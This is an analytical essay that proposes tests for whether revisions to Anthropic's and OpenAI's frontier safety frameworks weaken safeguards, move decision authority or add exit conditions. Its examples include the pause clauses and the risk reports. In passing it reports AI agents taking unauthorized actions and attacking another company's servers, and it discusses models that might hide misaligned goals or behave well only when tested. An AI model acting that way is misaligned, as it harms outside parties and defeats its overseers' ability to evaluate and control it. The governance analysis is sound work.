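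Version 3.0 contains no list of controls for future levels of capability. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and recommends instead that a developer make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. There is a good case for this approach, because controls go out of date, and a company can install every control on a list and still be open to an attack that nobody had thought of. To make a good argument, the company has to identify the attackers and explain why they would fail.

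However, outsiders can check whether a control exists much more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It names measures that a strong argument will "likely" require, but "likely" means that none of them is compulsory. In terms of the seven parts, the standard is now that the argument must be strong, and the developer decides what counts as strong. Unless the developer can show that every argument it would accept includes protections at least as strong as those on the old list, the answer is "cannot tell".

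Developers can avoid this by keeping a minimum standard alongside the argument. Anthropic did so for existing models when it promised classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It can replace those with a different safeguard, as long as the new one is at least as robust. An outside tester could check this by running the same attacks against both.

#### Goals that bind nobody

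Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments but will be graded in public. The verb doesn't always show whether a plan is a goal or a firm commitment. In the table of safeguards in version 3.0, Anthropic writes "we will" above its plans for security research, the same verb it used for firm promises in version 2.2. But according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, including in the Roadmap, so some of these plans are no firmer than goals.

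Turning a requirement into a goal is a reduction, but it is less clear whether lowering something that was always a goal should count as one. Never counting it would encourage developers to write everything as goals, while always counting it would encourage them to set easy ones. A workable compromise is to treat a goal as required if it replaced a requirement. Anthropic's security research goals would qualify because they replaced its ASL-4 security requirement. For other goals, a developer would only have to keep its promises to publish them, grade itself against them, and not lower them merely because it had failed to meet them.

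Replacing a goal that the developer has met does not reduce a required safeguard. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic replaced its goal of launching ambitious security research projects with more detailed goals for the projects it had since launched.

### How reliable the comparison is

Careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a commitment became weaker, so a developer should have at least two people who did not draft the revision compare the texts separately. Their overall rate of agreement is a misleading measure of reliability. Suppose two readers compare 100 pairs of old and new commitments, and each marks 20 as weaker. Both mark the same 15 pairs, and neither marks 75. They agree on 90% of all pairs, but disagree on 10 of the 25 that at least one of them marked as weaker.

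Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two readers who each marked 20 pairs at random would agree on about 68% of the total, so kappa here is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. For this test, a pair that only one reader marks should count as "cannot tell". The developer can discuss such pairs with the readers, but shouldn't settle them by averaging.

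Language models could do much of this work, especially in building an inventory for a rewrite, where a person would otherwise have to search a long document for each old commitment. Their accuracy needs measuring first. Past revisions make a poor test, because a model's training data may include what critics wrote about them. A better test is to plant known weakenings in a framework, such as "is required" changed to "is expected", and count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

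The effect of a model's errors depends on how many weakenings a revision contains. If a model finds 90% of planted weakenings and its misses are independent, it would almost certainly find at least one in a rewrite with ten, which is enough for a yes. But it would find all ten only about a third of the time, so the reviewers' list would usually be incomplete. In a revision with a single weakening, like the insider footnote, it would wrongly answer no 10% of the time. People should therefore read short revisions in full, whatever the model reports. For long ones, the developer should publish the model's name and instructions so that others can repeat the comparison with a model the developer didn't choose.

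## Does the revision move decision authority?

A framework's rules leave a lot to judgment. Someone has to decide whether test results mean that a model has reached a capability threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and how to read an unclear sentence. A revision can keep every threshold and safeguard and still change the outcome by giving these decisions to someone else.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of decision-maker can matter. Suppose they release an AI model when *p* × *H* is less than *B*, where *p* is the probability that the release leads to a catastrophe, *H* is the weight they put on the catastrophe and *B* is the weight they put on the benefit. They then accept any risk below *B* ÷ *H*. With invented numbers, a director who weighs the catastrophe 1,000 times as heavily as the benefit accepts a risk of up to 0.1%, while an executive who weighs it 200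 times as heavily accepts up to 0.5%. Both can read the same report and follow the same framework in good faith, yet the executive will tolerate five times as much risk.

That is the argument for asking whether a revision moves a safety decision to someone less independent of commercial management.

A person or body can have four powers over a decision: to recommend, to decide, to be consulted, and to veto. The screener lists the decisions that a framework assigns and records who holds each power before and after the revision. If a more independent body loses any of the four, the revision moves decision authority, even if the same person still makes the final decision. Otherwise the test would miss a revision that kept the chief executive as the decision maker but removed everyone who could object.

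### Anthropic's decision rights

The table shows who holds these powers in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Most of the decisions go through the Risk Report, the company's periodic public assessment of the dangers its models pose.

| Decision | Recommends | Decides | Consulted or told | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model has reached a threshold | Staff experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, after the decision | Nobody named |
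| Safeguards are adequate | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, after the decision | Nobody named |
| Develop or deploy a model | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, after the decision | Nobody named |
| Go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust | Board and Trust, since both must approve |
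| Depart from a safeguard described in a Risk Report | Nobody named | Nobody named | The public, usually in a later Risk Report | Nobody named |
| Interpret the policy | Nobody named | Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Change the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust | Nobody besides the board |

Oddly, Anthropic's policy requires board approval to correct a typo in the policy but not to release a new model.

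The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already made these decisions under version 2.2, but Anthropic required them to share a deployment decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.4, they must share their decisions "promptly" after approving a Risk Report. Since Risk Reports don't accompany every release, a model could be in public use before the board sees a report that covers it.

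This change does move decision authority, although Anthropic could fairly reply that the board had no formal veto over a release under either version. Directors who learn of a release in advance can ask questions or tell the chief executive to wait, but if they learn of it later, they can only ask for a withdrawal, which harms the company far more than a delay. The Trust's regular briefings on training and test results may make up for some of the loss, but Anthropic doesn't promise a briefing before any particular release.

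Authority over responses to rivals moved the other way. In version 2.2, Anthropic's right to lower safeguards in response to rivals was in a footnote to the clause on policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Under version 3.4, decisions that rest mainly on comparisons with rivals need approval from both the board and the Trust, so the Trust has gained a veto.

This veto applies only if the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, and Anthropic doesn't specify who judges that. In practice it will probably be the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, because they approve the report that contains the argument. Anthropic handles a similar problem better elsewhere in the policy, where a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust thinks so. If Anthropic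 applied the same rule to comparisons with rivals, the Trust could decide for itself that its veto applies.

Exceptions have become less formal. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve an interim measure in place of a required safeguard, but they had to share their plan with the board and the Trust. Version 3.4 has no equivalent clause and does not name anyone who must approve a departure from the safeguards in a Risk Report. When a revision removes a named approver, the screener should assume that the decision falls to whoever runs the system day to day, and answer yes.

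Under version 2.2, either the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive could settle unintended ambiguities in the policy, and Anthropic aimed to clear them up in the next update. Version 3.4 leaves interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer alone, which makes the process slightly more independent, but it no longer includes the aim of clearing up ambiguities. Interpretation matters more now that so much depends on whether an argument is "strong" or a model "significantly more capable". Anthropic could make these interpretations easier to trust by publishing each one when the officer makes it.

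The procedure for changing the policy is the same in both versions, except for the notice that outsiders get. Anthropic previously promised to publish a new version before any change took effect. It may now publish on the effective date, so critics may have no time to object before a change applies.

#### More power for the Trust

In version 3.2, Anthropic let the Trust request an external review of any Risk Report, or part of one, and approve the reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the Trust. Without a request from the Trust, Anthropic commits to an external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The Trust can now ask for a review well before a model is that capable.

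The answer to the authority question for version 3.2 is no, because every power it moved went to a more independent body. The effect is limited, though, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will usually have made their decision before the reviews are finished. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. Until that happens, the Trust has gained a way to find out about a bad decision but not to prevent one.

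Anthropic also made it easier for staff to report breaches of the policy. Version 2.2 let them notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously and provided a way to escalate reports about the officer's conduct to the board. Under version 3.4, staff can also send reports to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer, and the board gets quarterly updates.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

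OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The table shows these roles in the second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

| Decision | Recommends | Decides | Oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has reached a threshold | Staff, in a Capabilities Report | Safety Advisory Group | Board committee |
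| Safeguards are adequate | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board committee |
| Deploy a model | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board committee |
| Lower safeguards because a rival has weaker ones | Nobody named in the clause | Nobody named in the clause | Nobody named in the clause |
| Interpret which models the framework covers | Nobody named | Safety Advisory Group | Board committee |
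| Change the framework | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board committee |

OpenAI differs most from Anthropic in who can change the framework (last row). OpenAI's management can change it on the advice of a management group, with the board committee overseeing the decision, whereas Anthropic's board has to approve the change.

OpenAI set up the advisory group in the 2023 beta version of its first framework to prepare the leadership and the board for safety decisions. *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a brief news digest from Sumability, reports that the group's recommendations went to the leadership and the board at the same time, and that the board could override the leadership. In the second framework, OpenAI sends the recommendations to the leadership for a final decision. If the digest is accurate, a screener should ask whether the board committee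 still receives recommendations when the leadership does, because a committee that sees only decisions may never learn that the advisers disagreed.

In September 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that OpenAI's safety committee would be able to delay model launches over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* adds that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would keep receiving technical reports on current and future models.

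In its November 2026 account of the safety reviews that models must now pass, OpenAI writes that their determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group examined every Capabilities Report. If "may" means that staff can now choose whether to consult the group, it has lost its automatic right of review. But the wording might only describe how OpenAI handles routine cases, so the answer is "cannot tell" until OpenAI publishes its rewritten framework.

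A screener also has to check whether a revision creates new decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Someone would have to judge that documentation. The researchers running the training know it best, but rejecting the documentation would stop their own work.

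OpenAI's rules are now in more than one document, so a revision could move a decision right from one to another. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. The baseline therefore has to include both.

### Ranking independence

A screener has to rank the old and new decision-makers, and their titles are a poor guide. When OpenAI (2024) formed its Safety and Security Committee that May, the four directors leading it included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. By September 2026, according to OpenAI Foundation, the committee belonged to the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter chaired it, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, was joining. The committee had kept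 its name but become much more independent of management.

Three facts are more useful than titles:

- who can dismiss the decision-maker or cut their pay;
- what they gain if the model is released, including shares and bonuses;
- whether they also have a job, such as running a product, that a delay would make harder.

If the new decision-maker is worse placed on any of these, the answer is yes. Adding them into a single score would let a developer offset a worse position on one with a better position on another, for example by moving a decision to someone who owns no shares but whom the chief executive can fire.

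By this standard, the chief executive ranks below a safety officer, who ranks below a board committee without executives. The board as a whole is harder to place because it may include executives and, at a listed company, its directors face pressure from shareholders. Outside reviewers usually rank highest, but they also need access to information. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher's complaint that OpenAI's embedded assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access".

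Joint decisions need a separate rule. If two people must both agree before a model goes ahead, the more cautious one can stop it, so the decision is at least as independent as that person. If either can approve alone, the less cautious one can approve it over the other's objection. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together, but the policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. A revision that changed "and" to "or", letting either approve alone, would therefore count as moving decision authority.

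### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Companies also move authority by reorganising staff, without changing the framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper said the team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff in existing teams became responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company called the change streamlining ahead of a stock-market listing.

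OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin acknowledged that she should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing, and noted that neither side disputed that the work was divided by subject.

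The two accounts would lead to different answers. If the subject leaders all work under the head of safety, as OpenAI says, the people who prepare the evidence may be as independent as before. If they work in teams that build or sell models, their managers have a stake in the results. A reorganisation could also leave nobody responsible for gathering recommendations from across the company, a job the 2023 framework gave to the Preparedness team. This matters because some dangers combine. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods could undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. A biology lead and a cyber lead working separately might each miss this combination, although the Safety Advisory Group could still catch it.

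On the public evidence, the answer is "cannot tell", but the test as described so far would not have been applied, because OpenAI didn't revise its framework. AI developers need a substitute for the quality assurance plan that covers a nuclear plant's organisation. The simplest would be a table of decision rights, published as part of the framework, that lists for each decision the posts involved, whom they report to, and whether executives may sit on any committee that oversees them. A reorganisation that changed the table would then count as a revision.

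This would add only a little work. The table would record posts, not people, so a developer could replace its head of safety without changing the table. It would cover perhaps a dozen posts in a company of thousands. OpenAI could have settled most of the August dispute by publishing two such tables, one from June and one from August.

### Speed and expertise as reasons to move a decision

Developers sometimes have good reasons to take a decision away from a more independent body. For example, version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework ended advance board approval of the company's tests. Few directors could judge a new biology test, and waiting for a board meeting could keep a worse test in use for months.

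The revision still moves decision authority, because those who choose the tests have a lot of influence over whether a model appears to pass them. Anthropic could have kept the board involved at a more suitable level by having it approve the standard that every test must meet, leave the choice of tests to the experts, and receive a list of substitutions with results from both the old and the new tests. The proposed relaxation of the nuclear rule on methods follows the same principle.

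Expertise is a better reason to change who recommends than to change who decides. A board can take advice from biologists without handing them the decision, and it can recruit directors who understand the subject, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Christiano. A developer that claims its board lacks the knowledge to judge a release should explain why advice or recruitment can't solve the problem.

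Speed is a convincing reason to let more people halt a model. A developer whose model is attacking someone else's servers can't wait for a committee to decide, and OpenAI's first framework gave the Safety Advisory Group a fast-track process for emergencies. Such a revision takes no power away from the board, provided that those people can't also restart the model, so the answer to this section's question is no.

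Decisions to go ahead are rarely as urgent. An exception might be releasing a model that could help defenders fix a serious security flaw before criminals exploit it. For such cases, the framework could let the chief executive approve a limited release that would end after, say, 14 days unless the board confirmed it. If a developer instead proposes to move release decisions to management permanently because the board is too slow, the screener should ask for the dates of past decisions. If they show that the board delayed urgent releases, that would support the move. Otherwise, the developer could schedule the board's review earlier.

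## Does the revision add an exit condition or make compliance harder to check?

A developer can leave a safeguard's wording unchanged and add a sentence elsewhere that lets it suspend the safeguard. It can also keep a duty but delete the report from which outsiders would have learned of a breach. A screener using only the first four questions can miss both changes. The safeguard question does cover certainty, but a screener who compares old and new commitments pair by pair may find that they all match and overlook a general exception in an appendix. That question also doesn't cover promises that aren't safeguards, such as a promise to pause or to publish.

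An exit condition can remove more protection than its wording suggests, because developers tend to write exit conditions for the times when the danger is greatest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard prevents 80% of the harm a model would otherwise cause, and that a new clause suspends it whenever a rival is racing ahead, which happens one year in ten. If a tenth of the harm would occur in those years, the safeguard still prevents 72% of the total. If half of it would, the safeguard prevents only 40%.

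### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a short section on marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what others already cause. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a category that OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

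- it assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If attackers can already get equally good help from an unprotected model, a second company's safeguards will stop few of them. The reasoning is much weaker for models that cause harm on their own. If two developers each run a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75%, so the second system nearly doubles the risk. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of risk. It also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which attackers can't use unless they steal them.

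The third condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but the least careful developer determines that level. One company with a High model and poor safeguards would be enough to trigger the exit clause, even if every other developer had excellent safeguards. The clause also has no end date, and OpenAI doesn't promise to restore its safeguards if that company improves its own.

The same framework contains a second, less guarded route. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, using any public evidence of their safeguards. None of the three conditions applies there, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. A strict exit clause gives little protection if the developer can reach the same result through an ordinary release decision.

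OpenAI promised in 2023 to release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. That promise had no exception for rivals' actions, so the adjustment clause adds an exit condition.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier promise to keep risk acceptable applied whether or not other developers did the same. This supports critics who say that earlier versions read as unconditional, although version 2.2 was not quite unconditional because of its footnote about rivals. A company that wants readers to know about an exit condition should put it beside the commitment.

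In Version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the unilateral promise with three commitments that depend on competitors, set out in Appendix A. It also moved state-level security to the recommendations for the industry.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
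| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protection matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

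"Highly capable" refers here to the threshold for automated research, so a model that could help a group create a new biological weapon triggers a delay under the first two scenarios only if it also crosses that threshold.

The first two scenarios leave out the case Anthropic says it fears, in which rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. That case may well be the usual one. The second scenario is particularly easy to rule out because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company could release Anthropic from the duty. With five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

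Uncertainty also works in the developer's favour. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. In the first scenario, the duty begins only when there is clear evidence of a lead, but ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has one. OpenAI's clause has the better default, because safeguards stay in force until OpenAI has confirmed that a rival lacks them.

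In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it may also pause in other circumstances, and it kept the line in version 3.4, writing that it "would strongly consider" doing so. The company was always free to pause, so the line doesn't restore the lost duty to pause. The board and the Trust must also approve decisions in which rivals' risks weigh heavily, which is a firmer check but doesn't require anyone to stop.

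### The argument from collective action

Anthropic defends Appendix A by arguing that a developer that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful companies and loses its ability to do safety research. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), it added that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation that is needed. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. That is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever carries on could take the lead.

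The argument that a pause would make the world more dangerous succeeds only if the pause raises the risk from rivals' models by more than it lowers the risk from the developer's own. Suppose a pause cuts the developer's contribution from 4 points of risk to 1. If its rivals' contribution rises from 6 to 8, the total falls from 10 to 9, but if theirs rises to 10, the total rises to 11. Version 3.0 contains no estimate of either change.

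A pause could also lower the risk from rivals if they paused too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices because recruits, customers and the media reward them. OpenAI did match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause. Still, the more Amodei is right that companies copy each other, the weaker the case against pausing alone.

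Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that he told Axios they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. His complaint about the industry is fair, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do once a race exists. It also applies less well to Amodei, who says he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state regulation and now proposes federal legislation.

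Anthropic's timing is harder to defend. No rival with weaker safeguards had yet caught up, so Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and, much as OpenAI did, added an exit condition that would apply if one caught up.

Appendix A also works badly if every developer adopts it. Two developers with identical appendices would not have to delay if neither was ahead and neither had strong safety measures, even if both would prefer a joint pause. A commitment to pause if named rivals pause on the same verifiable terms would let them pause together. It would also fit Anthropic's position in June, but none of the three scenarios includes such a commitment.

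Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. This is a good objection because a promise that depends only on what a company believes is almost impossible for others to enforce.

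### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflates these measures with a separate decision to delay training the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them, reporting that Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January and that Amodei described this six-week delay as proactive, not a response to a safety or security risk.

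Anthropic had already paused training under the new policy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in the summer. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old roles.

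Anthropic thus paused at least twice after dropping its promise to pause, so critics who took version 3.0 to mean that it would never stop were wrong. The November release pause probably went beyond what the policy required. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but Amodei complained that they fell short of a higher standard for more capable models. His reason doesn't match any scenario in Appendix A either.

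This is somewhat uncertain because Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated an unspecified part of its policy shortly before its stock-market listing. A clause that outsiders haven't connected with the pause may have contributed to it.

The pauses are poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it and investors wanted a release. Amodei called the delays costly, but the shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic also chose when to stop and will choose when to resume. Amodei said only that the classifiers must meet the standard the company believes more capable models require, so an outsider couldn't show that it had resumed too early.

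The screener's answer on version 3.0 stays yes because the test compares texts. A company that has paused voluntarily can turn its conduct into a commitment by writing the rule it followed into its framework. The wording would need care, because a company can end an experiment without breaking a promise. For example, Johnson says Anthropic will "experiment with" a 14-day wait before using new models in research, while Scripps News says it is implementing the wait.

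### What an outsider could find false

The exit question also asks whether compliance can be checked. For any duty, a screener should be able to name something an outsider could observe that would show a breach. How easy this is depends a good deal on the form of the developer's reports.

#### A test result

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

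An outsider can check the dates, and the bounty hunters know what they found. Anyone can also ask why the comparison used only biological classifiers when the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, by judging whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate". An independent tester given both sets of jailbreaks could reach a different answer.

#### A published argument

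Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that show up across many situations but that no one has noticed. It supports this with four claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and an alignment assessment. Anthropic rates the problem "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

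No single event could prove "somewhat unlikely" false, but an outsider can test the reasoning. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is the probability someone starting at even odds would reach from that kind of evidence alone. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, together they lower the probability to about 0.6%. If they all share one weakness, such as models that behave well whenever they recognise a test, the combined figure could be as high as 15%. An advantage of publishing the whole argument is that critics can challenge the assumption of independence without seeing any secret data.

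#### A redacted report

When a company blacks out part of a report, readers can still find contradictions in what remains, but they can't tell whether the missing part supports the conclusion. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, so readers know where the gaps are. It also aims to justify each redaction briefly, but checking whether the justifications are true would require the full text.

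Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who have that text. Previously all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report, whereas Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted one. Anthropic's reason, that some material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, is respectable. The exit question is better read as covering this change, though it literally concerns only outsiders, because outsiders mostly depend on employees to learn that a redaction hides something important. The same revision lets Anthropic split external review among several reviewers, provided that at least one sees each part. This would make it easier to miss an error that only appears when two parts are read together.

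Embedded evaluators could close some of these gaps. Johnson reports that the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. thezvi thinks the access has fallen short of what was promised, partly because labs want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that companies could game risk reports, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53. If two documents describe the same duty differently, outsiders need to know which one they can hold the company to.

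The test result is the easiest of the three forms to refute, but it can be accurate and still have little to do with the danger. The argument addresses the danger directly but is harder to refute. A developer could get most of both benefits by stating, next to each claim in its argument, the result that would make it withdraw the claim.

### Wording tests

A screener can begin by marking every word in the new text that could open an exit, such as "unless", "until", "if" and "where feasible", and then work through five checks:

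1. Could a commitment in the baseline now stop applying without another revision?
2. Who judges whether the condition holds?
3. If nobody can tell, does the commitment stay in force?
4. Does the commitment return when the condition ends?
5. Could an outsider have discovered a breach under the old text that they would miss under the new one?

If the answer to the first or fifth question is yes, the revision adds an exit condition. The other three questions help reviewers judge how dangerous the exit is. A new promise that is conditional from the start doesn't count, because it doesn't let any existing commitment lapse.

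| Clause | Can an existing commitment lapse? | If nobody can tell whether the condition holds | Could outsiders miss more breaches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | Yes, the safeguards in one capability area | The safeguards stay | No, if OpenAI acknowledges each adjustment | Yes |
| Appendix A, first two scenarios | Yes, the duty to pause in every other case | Anthropic has no duty to delay | Yes, because the duty depends on its view of rivals | Yes |
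| Appendix A, third scenario | No, the duty is new | Anthropic has no duty, as before | No | No |
| Version 3.1, pausing in other cases | No | Nothing changes | No | No |
| Version 3.4, notices of redactions | No | Not applicable | No, they would miss fewer | No |
| Version 3.4, unredacted reports for at least 200 staff | No | Not applicable | Yes, if they rely on staff to report them | Yes |

OpenAI's clause and Appendix A get the same answer, but reviewers should treat them differently. OpenAI's exit requires evidence and a public statement, and its main faults are that it has no end date and that there is a second route beside it. Anthropic could repair Appendix A by making delay the default, with an exception only when it publishes evidence that a named rival is close and less careful, and by making each exception expire after, say, 90 days. The revision would still get a yes when compared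 with version 2.2, but reviewers would have much less to object to.

A revision can add an exit by changing a definition, and searching for conditional words won't find it. The duties to delay in Appendix A apply only to highly capable models. If version 3.4 raised the threshold for automated research, as it may have, those duties now begin later, even though Anthropic didn't change the scenarios themselves. The screener therefore has to trace each changed definition to every clause that uses it.

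## Whether an improvement elsewhere can excuse a weakening

A developer rarely has to defend a weakening on its own, because it can include improvements in the same revision and defend the revision as a whole. An offset is an improvement that a developer offers as an excuse for a weakening elsewhere in the framework.

A test can allow netting, so that a revision passes if the framework as a whole ends up at least as safe as before. Or it can require the revision to pass each question separately, so that an improvement on one can't offset a weakening on another. Netting is appealing because people should care about the total risk, but somebody has to measure both the improvement and the weakening.

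### A loss anyone can count and a gain nobody can

Suppose a framework requires classifiers to block 95% of dangerous requests. A revision lowers the figure to 90% and adds a quarterly public report on the classifiers' failures. Of every 1,000 dangerous requests, 100 now get through instead of 50. The developer argues that the reports will lead it to fix weaknesses faster and so prevent some of the harm. To offset the lower requirement, the reports would have to prevent half the harm from the requests that get through.

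Suppose the reports actually prevent 40% of the harm. The remaining harm equals that of 60 requests, up from 50 before the revision, so the revision leaves people less safe. But the developer can't observe the 40% and has to estimate it. If its estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, half the time it will estimate 60%, conclude that harm will fall to 40 requests' worth, and adopt the revision. The other half of the time it will estimate 20% and reject it. Netting therefore lets through half of these harmful revisions even when the developer is honest and right on average. A developer that wants cheaper classifiers will also be tempted to round its estimate up, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

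If the tests are separate, the screener needs only the two classifier figures to answer the safeguard question. The answer is yes, and someone with less to gain reviews the estimate.

### How nuclear operators combine changes

Under Section 50.59, a change that meets any one of eight criteria needs approval, however well it does on the others. Pietrangelo (1999) sent the NRC a draft of NEI 96-07, the nuclear industry's guide to the rule, on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute. Under that draft, operators should assess a change against each criterion separately, and they can't offset an increase in an accident's frequency by reducing its consequences. The NRC endorsed the finished revision of the guide in November 2000.

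This approach requires a rule about what counts as one change. An operator that upgrades a pump may also have to alter the cooling water that serves it, and evaluating the new pump with the old cooling would make little sense. The draft lets an operator evaluate changes together if one makes the other necessary, or if together they are meant to solve a design or operational problem. Unrelated changes made at the same time need separate evaluations.

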